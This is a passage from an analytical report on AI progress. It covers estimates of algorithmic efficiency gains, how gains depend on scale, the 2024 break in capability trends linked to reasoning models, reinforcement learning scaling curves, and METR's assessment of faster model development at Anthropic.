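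A newer study replaced loss with a general measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that the score S rises with training compute F as

S = k·log F + b

Here b measures the quality of the algorithms and data, and k is the slope. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation used the same recipe for models of several sizes. They then calculated how fast b rose among leading models and converted that rise into compute savings.

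| Models used to estimate the slope | Slope k | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6-fold |

The central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, twice the older figure of about threefold, with a range from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, the slope that measures how quickly the score rises with compute. If compute raises the score only slowly, more of the improvement must come from better algorithms. The calculation divides by k inside an exponential, so lowering k by about a third turns a fivefold gain into a twentyfold one.

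Ho and colleagues don't know why the slope was lower for Llama 3.1 and are somewhat suspicious of it. If the difference is real, the lines for successive generations are not parallel, and no single yearly factor can describe progress at every scale. They acknowledge that the compute needed might fall faster at 10^25 FLOPs than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this and assumed that it does not.

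### Taking the gain apart

Ho's own best guess, including the later stages of training, is now that algorithms become about ten times more efficient each year. Epoch AI points out in its newsletter that this is strange, because at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be roughly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks have similar designs.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind such numbers. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Applying normalization before each part of a layer instead of after it made the largest difference. It cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a larger saving than switching from SGD to AdamW. A newer way of encoding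 word order cut compute by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17.

The combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Based on the separate measurements, the four refinements that distinguish a modern transformer from an early one should together give a 3.55-fold saving, but the fitted curves show a saving of only 1.33-fold. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain is 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributes.

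The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The individual training curves give a 2.7-fold saving for the four refinements and a 5.9-fold saving for the whole path. If those curves are used throughout, the separate gains multiply to about 7.8-fold, not far above 5.9. Overlap between improvements is plausible, but comparing 7.9 with 21.7 probably overstates its size.

By either measure, the gains at this tiny scale are far below 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore extended their fitted curves to the compute levels of 2023 and included two gains they had estimated rather than measured, a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models and the calculated gain from Chinchilla's rule. The total gain was 3,360-fold relative to an LSTM. The table's shares and its last row before the total are calculated from their figures.

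| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts (assumed constant) | 2 | 9% |
| Everything else tested | 1.3 | 3% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Successive gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and each gain's share of the total can be measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

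The scale-dependent share would be even higher if the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. Gundlach's team took its compute levels from the trend among notable models, not the largest runs, and a Chinchilla gain of 3.7 corresponds to about 10^22 FLOPs. At roughly that scale, Tian and colleagues estimate a six- or sevenfold gain from mixture-of-experts models. With a sixfold gain, the total would be about 10,000-fold and the scale-dependent share would be 97%.

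An earlier version used the same method and estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold, but its LSTMs had at most 11.2 million parameters instead of 20.5 million, and the team had tuned the learning rates differently. The new runs changed the transformer's estimated gain for 2017 only modestly, but extrapolating the curves by several orders of magnitude turned that into a much larger revision. The scale-dependent share was 89% in the earlier version and hardly changed. It is therefore more reliable than the total, although it depends on the same extrapolation.

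Two omitted improvements could account for much of the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 1.68-fold gain from better tokenizers and up to a threefold gain from better training text, but consider both too uncertain to include. Together they would multiply the total by at most about five. The resulting agreement shows that a handful of changes could produce a gain that seems to require a steady stream of inventions, but it is not strong confirmation, because both totals are uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

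### Progress without new inventions

If an efficiency gain grows with compute, it also grows over time when developers train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithms. Only the training compute changes, growing about fourfold each year, as is usual among notable models.

The efficiency of these models improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the gap between the two curves widens as the models get larger. The gain is always twofold when measured against a dense transformer, so the rate of progress is zero. Both measurements are correct. The first is based on how much compute an LSTM would need to match each model, and the second on how much a dense transformer would need.

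The figure of zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models have a constant advantage. If the advantage grows as Tian's formula implies, the same models would show progress of about 15% a year when compared with dense transformers, but still zero when compared with another mixture-of-experts model of the same design.

In the historical trend, a single change in the scaling exponent in 2017 would look like years of steady engineering rather than a sudden jump in efficiency, because its gain was modest at first and grew as companies spent more. A smooth trend is therefore no evidence that progress came from many small steps. A high rate of progress against an old reference algorithm also does not guarantee that researchers are still improving on the current one.

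However, scale-dependence cannot explain everything, because capabilities also improved in a year when training compute grew little, as Epoch AI's newsletter points out. Ho considers better data a more likely explanation for that improvement.

### Better text or better recipes

The fits to published models cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because either can help a model learn more from each token. Ho and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study.

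Some savings from data also depend partly on how compute is counted. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the original. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if one ignores the teacher's training compute. Synthetic text written by a larger model raises the same problem. The 2025 study left out distilled models for this reason.

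In September 2026, researchers directly measured how much training recipes and training text each contributed. They trained models on combinations of seven recipes and seven public collections of web text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and covered the architecture, optimizer and training settings. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so the researchers compared the models by their average scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newest text reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, while the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

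The gains from the newer recipe and the newer text overlap, much like those from the components of Gundlach's transformer. Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but the newest recipe with the newest text was only about 15-fold more compute-efficient than the oldest pair, or about a third of the product. The researchers still describe the contributions as mostly independent because their effects on test scores roughly add up.

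A 15-fold gain in six years is 57% a year. At threefold a year, the rate in the 2024 study, the gain would have been about 700-fold. Part of the difference may come from the tests and the choice of recipes, since the experiment used one public recipe per year and tuned mainly the learning rate. But the gain at 10^19 FLOPs would also be small if the most valuable changes help mainly in larger runs. The comparison also leaves out the move from LSTMs to transformers, because it starts in 2019.

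The 12-fold gain from text may not hold at larger scales. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by the research organisation Forethought, found that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but becomes less useful as compute grows. With enough compute, it was best not to filter at all. A likely reason is that low-quality text takes up more of a small model's limited capacity than of a large model's. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat the same pages many times.

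If this pattern is general, filtering flattens the scaling curve. By the exponent criterion, filtering would be a step backwards, even though better text gave the larger of the two gains measured at 10^19 FLOPs. The flatter curve may still be compatible with the theory that choosing the most informative examples can make error fall exponentially, because the theory requires a very good way to recognise them, and the filters used for web text are much cruder.

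### Progress with fixed compute

Whether algorithms improve without larger training runs matters most in the debate about a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms, and the better systems then do research faster still, while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. Many models of the process depend on a number called r:

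r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1, doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency and progress accelerates, whereas diminishing returns slow progress if r is below 1. Researchers usually estimate r from past progress, so any bias in the historical rate carries over to the forecast. Replacing a rate of threefold a year with tenfold roughly doubles r, because the logarithm of 10 is about twice that of 3.

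The historical rate includes gains that appeared only because training runs grew. Forethought estimated the size of this effect from the first version of the paper by Gundlach's team, which gave a total gain of 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or a doubling every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOPs, the same inventions would have given a 155-fold gain, or a doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the transformer alone, so progress after its introduction was much slower than a doubling every 13 months.

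The difference also affects policy. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOPs. It would also restrict algorithmic research, because efficiency gains of threefold a year would erode the limit. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would match a run of 2.4×10^26 FLOPs with the original algorithms. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, it would match a run of only 2.5×10^25 FLOPs. Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs would work better than people thought and that there is less need to restrict research.

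But the same evidence can also support a forecast of faster progress. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worthwhile, as Forethought suggests, past progress at 10^18 FLOPs is weak evidence of what researchers would find at 10^27 or 10^32. If compute stopped growing at a high level, researchers might still have many improvements left to explore. This is more a reason for uncertainty about r than for expecting a high value. After weighing the same considerations for Epoch AI, Ho thought an explosion less likely than before but did not rule it out.

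Tom Davidson, first author of the 2023 paper on compute-equivalent gains, argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the bias is real but small in the measurements that matter. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and the next one with 3×10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about threefold.

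To remove the bias, the company should test the 2026 algorithms with the amount of compute it used in 2025. If the resulting smaller model matches what the old algorithms achieve with 2.5×10^25 FLOPs, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. This lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. The error is small because the reference algorithm is only a year old and compute has only tripled since then.

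The slopes measured in experiments support this argument. If compute triples, Tian's formula raises the gain from mixture-of-experts models by about 12%, and even the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by only about half. A comparison that still used the LSTM after six years of growing compute would exaggerate the gain more than twentyfold. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which measurement of progress to put into the formula for r, and less about algorithms. Forethought's concern applies to most public estimates, because they fit a single trend to many years of data. Davidson's reply applies to figures that companies calculate privately, and Davidson is guessing how they calculate them.

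The correction takes the algorithms discovered in 2026 as given, but a company that had not increased its compute might not have discovered all of them. Researchers notice a scale-dependent improvement more easily in a large experiment, where its advantage stands out from the effects of imperfect tuning. On the other hand, they chose those algorithms for a larger run, and with fixed compute they might have found others that worked better at the old size.

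A frontier company could cheaply train a model of last year's size with this year's recipe, and Davidson urges companies to publish such comparisons.

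## Reasoning models and the 2024 break in capability trends

The efficiency estimates in the previous section mostly concern pretraining. In 2024, developers also began to scale up a second stage of training, the change Amodei calls "shifting the paradigm". Several measures of AI capability have since risen about twice as fast as before. This is a steeper slope over time, whereas the exponent criterion requires a steeper slope over compute. Faster growth in efficiency or compute could double the slope over time without changing the slope over compute, and the available evidence can be explained without such a change.

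### What changed in 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. To train a reasoning model, a developer takes a pretrained model and applies reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, with intermediate steps before the final answer. The program checks the attempts, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. Reasoning models also write much more before they answer than earlier models did, so they use more compute for each question.

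The new reinforcement learning stage used little compute at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its April 2025 successor, o3.

### How the two main capability scores work

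Most single tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The combined capability score of Ho and colleagues avoids this problem, and Epoch AI now publishes it as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that model m's result on test b is

result = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly results improve as capability rises. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. A computer program finds the values that best reproduce all the known results, so two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same test. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

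METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a more concrete meaning. It measures how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of mostly software tasks, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write METR's formula for the chance of success as

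p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where h is the model's horizon, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR added longer ones as models improved. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

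### Slope over time and slope over compute

In Ho and colleagues' formula for algorithmic progress, the score rises with the logarithm of training compute F. Expressing the quality of the algorithms as an efficiency Q turns the formula into

S = k · log(Q · F) + constant

Here k is the slope over effective compute, Q · F. If compute grows by a factor f each year and efficiency by a factor q, the yearly rise in the score is

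k(log q + log f)

A chart of scores against release dates shows only this product. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling the yearly rise in scores would then require either twice the slope or 144-fold yearly growth in effective compute, since log 144 is twice log 12. The table lists several ways to double the yearly rise.

| What changes | Slope | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency |
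|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | k | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| Slope only | 2k | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| Efficiency only | k | 4-fold | 36-fold |
| Compute only | k | 48-fold | 3-fold |
| Slope and efficiency | 1.35k | 4-fold | 10-fold |

The last four rows produce the same trend, and measuring efficiency against an old model doesn't distinguish them either. If the slope doubles, a developer using the old recipe would need 144 times as much compute each year to keep up. Physical compute grows only fourfold, so the compute-equivalent gain over the old recipe grows 36-fold a year, as in the efficiency row.

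The slope k is also not the scaling exponent γ. If the score rises in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of reducible loss, k equals γ times a conversion factor, so doubling k would require doubling γ unless the conversion factor also changed. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the whole move from the LSTM to the transformer raised γ by less than 40%, so a doubling within a year or two would be extraordinary. Sustained efficiency growth of 36-fold a year would also be extraordinary, but a large one-off gain could produce that rate briefly.

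Ho and colleagues estimated k from Llama models that all came out before o1-preview, so their estimate cannot show whether reasoning training changed k. A series of reasoning models of several sizes, trained with one recipe and with both training stages scaled up together, would be much better evidence than another year of release dates.

A developer can also greatly increase the compute used in one stage of training while barely changing the total. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. Any improvement then looks like an efficiency gain, even though reinforcement learning compute has grown tenfold. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* explains the faster trend this way. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth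 in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. The reasoning is sound, but the predicted slowdown is not yet visible, and progress at Anthropic sped up again after October 2025.

### Finding and dating the break

Epoch AI first dated the change using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had the highest ECI score when they came out. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and chose the one with the smallest squared error.

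| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85-fold | 1.3- to 3.1-fold |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using information criteria, which penalise each extra parameter. With 17 observations, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds 2.8 points per parameter and the Akaike criterion (AIC) adds 2, and lower scores are better. The two-line model scored 47.0 on BIC and 43.6 on AIC, compared with 50.4 and 48.8 for one line. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, the two-line model scored better about 80% of the time on BIC and 90% on AIC. This is fairly good evidence against a constant pace, but Epoch AI did not compare the break with a smooth acceleration.

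The interval for the speed-up is too wide to show what caused it. If k is unchanged, the growth rates from the example imply that efficiency must grow about 6-fold a year for a 1.3-fold speed-up, 25-fold for a 1.85-fold speed-up, and 550-fold for a 3.1-fold speed-up.

The same method puts the break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. That is just after o1-preview's release, but the ECI break is five months before the release, and its 90% interval also ends before then. The ECI break may be early because the method required the two trend lines to meet. If reasoning models caused both a sudden jump and a faster trend in September 2024, a line through the later models, extended backwards, would cross the older trend before September. At the slopes Epoch AI found, a jump of only three points would move the crossing back by five months.

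GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model 13 months later scored only 127.3. Any method that looks for a change in the rate of progress will tend to place it near the end of such a slow period. The best score then rose quickly, from 132.3 in May 2024 to 142.3 in December with the full version of o1, which was more than a year's progress at the old rate.

Other methods fit the two lines separately. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, uses a Chow scan. The scan tries every model release date with at least three models on each side, fits separate lines before and after it, and measures how much better they fit than a single line. The date with the largest improvement becomes the break. Searching many dates for the best one makes a break look more convincing than it is, so *TasteVal* repeats the search in every resampled dataset when calculating the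 uncertainty of the later trend.

Ho and colleagues tested how often their own version of the two-line method gives a false positive. In simulated data where progress never accelerated, the method showed a speed-up of at least twofold in 38% of cases on average. With moderate noise, it usually detected a real twofold speed-up within two or three months. Applied to the historical data, it showed a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, just below their threshold. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, which seems right given how often it gives false positives.

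### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports a more demanding test. It uses four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the time in years, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

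| Curve | Formula | Pattern of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Possible jump and change of pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break chosen by BIC | Possible change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
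| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0 − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation to the fitted data and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. It also removed observations to see whether their ranking changed, and prepared the data in four ways, partly to check that more frequent releases did not create a false acceleration.

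Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. The reasoning split performed best across them, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as fast as for other models. But several accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A jump followed by a steeper line suggests one important change in 2024, while an exponential suggests that progress was speeding up throughout and would have kept doing so without any particular invention.

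The slow trend for non-reasoning models may also exaggerate the difference. Once companies had reasoning training, they had less reason to put their best work into models without it, so the two groups differ in more than that one technique. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and using more compute to answer all spread within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

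WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in reinforcement learning. However, the data cover only about a year of models before the change, so the analysis could have missed a break. The three measures that did accelerate emphasize mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers. If progress was slower on tasks without such checks, part of the change in slope comes from the choice of tests.

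Other curves suggest a slowdown. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that it had already passed its steepest point in June 2025. They also fitted a product of two S-curves, one for the base model, which was steepest in November 2024, and one for reasoning, which was steepest in June 2026. In such a model, each new technique takes over as the last one levels off, and the product can look exponential for years.

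Ge and colleagues presented this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and the single S-curve soon proved wrong. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its steepest point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of about three to four hours. Epoch AI's data give Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 4.8 hours, with a wide margin of error, and later models have gone much further. The comparison of fits also favoured the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself instead of its logarithm. On that scale, early models with horizons of seconds or minutes have little effect on the comparison.

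### Reasoning training as a compute-equivalent gain

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect as reasoning training. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test results for OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's result and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ratio was about nine.

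They repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests and with other pairs of models. The gains ranged from about 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of 10x. They thought reasoning training had plausibly been a larger improvement than the transformer or mixture-of-experts models, at least on these tests. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 77-fold gain for the transformer, which suggests that the transformer was the larger improvement, but such rankings depend heavily on the compute level and the test.

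The tenfold gain comes from both training and longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the two effects. They assumed the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and found that the two contributed roughly equally, which for a tenfold gain means about threefold each. Extended thinking made answers 10 to 20 times as long. Training compute does not include the compute used to generate these longer answers, so a company that answers billions of questions saves less than the tenfold figure suggests.

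The estimates have other weaknesses. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which base model became which reasoning model. The fitted curve also combines GPT models from different years, so some general algorithmic progress is counted as an effect of compute. Ho and Berg warn that this could make them underestimate the gain from reasoning. The gain varies by task. About a tenth of a wider set of tests showed essentially no improvement, and performance at guessing where a photograph was taken barely improved.

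The tenfold figure is uncertain, but it helps to explain the break. With the growth rates in the example, a 1.85-fold speed-up means that the annual growth factor for effective compute is about eight times what it was on the old trend. From April 2024 to December 2025, the extra growth comes to about 34-fold. A single tenfold gain would account for around two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale, and scaling reinforcement learning from a small base could plausibly have supplied the remaining 3.4-fold. This is only a rough check, because it applies a gain measured on mathematics and science to a general index, but it shows that the trend could have broken without any change in k.

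### Ceilings and speed in reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues studied how performance grows within the new stage, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at unseen problems that were correct, and fitted

R(C) = R0 + (Rmax − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

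Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone, R0 is the starting pass rate, and Rmax is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run correctly predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

A better method can raise the performance ceiling or approach the same ceiling faster. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, larger batches and longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the final level. Updating the model continuously, so that chips spent less time waiting, mainly increased the speed. Some changes to the ceiling came from details too minor to count as a new paradigm. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the baseline method raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but the same fix made little difference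 to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place.

Ranking methods by the exponent B can therefore give the wrong order. The table uses invented values to compare a steep method with a low ceiling (B = 2, ceiling 0.55, midpoint 2,000 GPU-hours) and a shallower method with a higher ceiling (B = 1.5, ceiling 0.65, midpoint 5,000 GPU-hours). Both start at 0.30.

| GPU-hours | Steeper method | Method with the higher ceiling |
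|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The method with the larger exponent performs better in small experiments and worse in large ones, but the exponent criterion is based on the opposite pattern. The difference at 16,000 GPU-hours also cannot be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, because the method with the larger exponent would not reach 0.60 with any amount of compute.

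At compute far above the midpoint, the distance from the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), so B then plays the same role as γ in pretraining, though their values are not comparable. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had a B of about 2, so ten times more compute removes 99% of the remaining gap once the model is close to its ceiling. In pretraining, with γ at 0.093, the same increase removes 19% of the reducible loss. The larger exponent does not make reinforcement learning a far better use of compute, because a run approaches its ceiling within a few orders of magnitude and then has little left to gain.

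The ceiling is also hard to estimate from short runs. When Khatri and colleagues fitted an ordinary power law to their largest run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0 or 0.74, depending on where the fitted data began. The S-curve gave 0.645 for both starting points, close to where the run flattened.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Over the first 200 training steps, both had an average R² above 0.99 and often looked almost identical. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Early data from reinforcement learning therefore cannot show how far further training will raise the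 score.

### Why one exponent cannot describe both stages

Even a perfect curve for reinforcement learning would describe only one starting model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the second stage depends on the first. They pretrained small transformers on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two stages. They summarised the results as

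R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log C_RL − log C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N is the model size, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the pass rate at C_ref, and g is the slope, the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL.

Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the slope rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, which they tested after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

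The slope over reinforcement learning compute can therefore rise without any improvement in the method. If a company multiplies both its pretraining text and its reinforcement learning compute by constant factors each year, both logarithms grow linearly. Their product grows with the square of time, so scores can accelerate this way. Shen and colleagues treat their formula as a local approximation for models far from a ceiling, and they tested it only on small models. Still, this effect is a third explanation for a break in the trend, besides a new slope and a faster rise in efficiency.

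The best division of compute also changes as the total grows. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. Fitting a single exponent to total compute therefore requires a rule for dividing it, and the mistake in Kaplan's rule shows how much a poor division can distort a slope. The amount of compute spent on answering also matters, because the same trained model scores higher when it thinks for longer. The exponent criterion was designed for a loss that falls towards a fixed floor as one quantity grows, but a reasoning model's score depends on at least three kinds of compute and approaches a ceiling that can change with the recipe.

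Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. Some think it mainly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing success on a single attempt with success on at least one of 1,024 attempts. In mathematics, training usually raised single-attempt success but lowered success over 1,024 attempts, so the model became more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised one model's success from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024 attempts.

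They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was absent from 16 attempts by the base model. Some of these strategies may have been rare rather than new, since 16 attempts are a small sample. Shen and colleagues examined rare moves more directly in chess, where training on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Making rare successes routine could raise test scores substantially with little training compute. This may explain how a training stage that initially used only a few percent as much compute as pretraining had an effect comparable to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

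## Faster progress at Anthropic since October 2025

Reasoning training was an obvious candidate cause of the 2024 break in capability trends. In November 2026, METR reported a newer break that no comparable public invention explains. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR thinks AI assistance in research now accounts for most of the speed-up. Later that month, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, which began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. Both changes are probably real, at least in part, but neither shows that a company has found a method with a higher scaling exponent.

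### METR's estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually close access to an AI company. METR had a small team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

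The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

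When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would probably exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of estimate greatly affects how much efficiency growth is needed to explain the speed-up. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, as in the earlier example, a 1.4-fold speed-up with no change in compute growth would require efficiency to grow about 8-fold a year, and a 1.9-fold speed-up would require about 28-fold.

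Unreleased models also affect the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. Mowshowitz thinks newer internal models make that explanation untenable and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, redrew METR's chart using only the largest model family at each date, which was Opus and then Mythos. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the points quite well. A larger model could therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

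METR's time horizons cover public models from several companies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The LessWrong post discussed in the previous section had estimated the same tenfold rate for the period after 2024, so the time horizons give no clear sign of a second, industry-wide doubling of the pace.

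### A late arrival of reasoning training?

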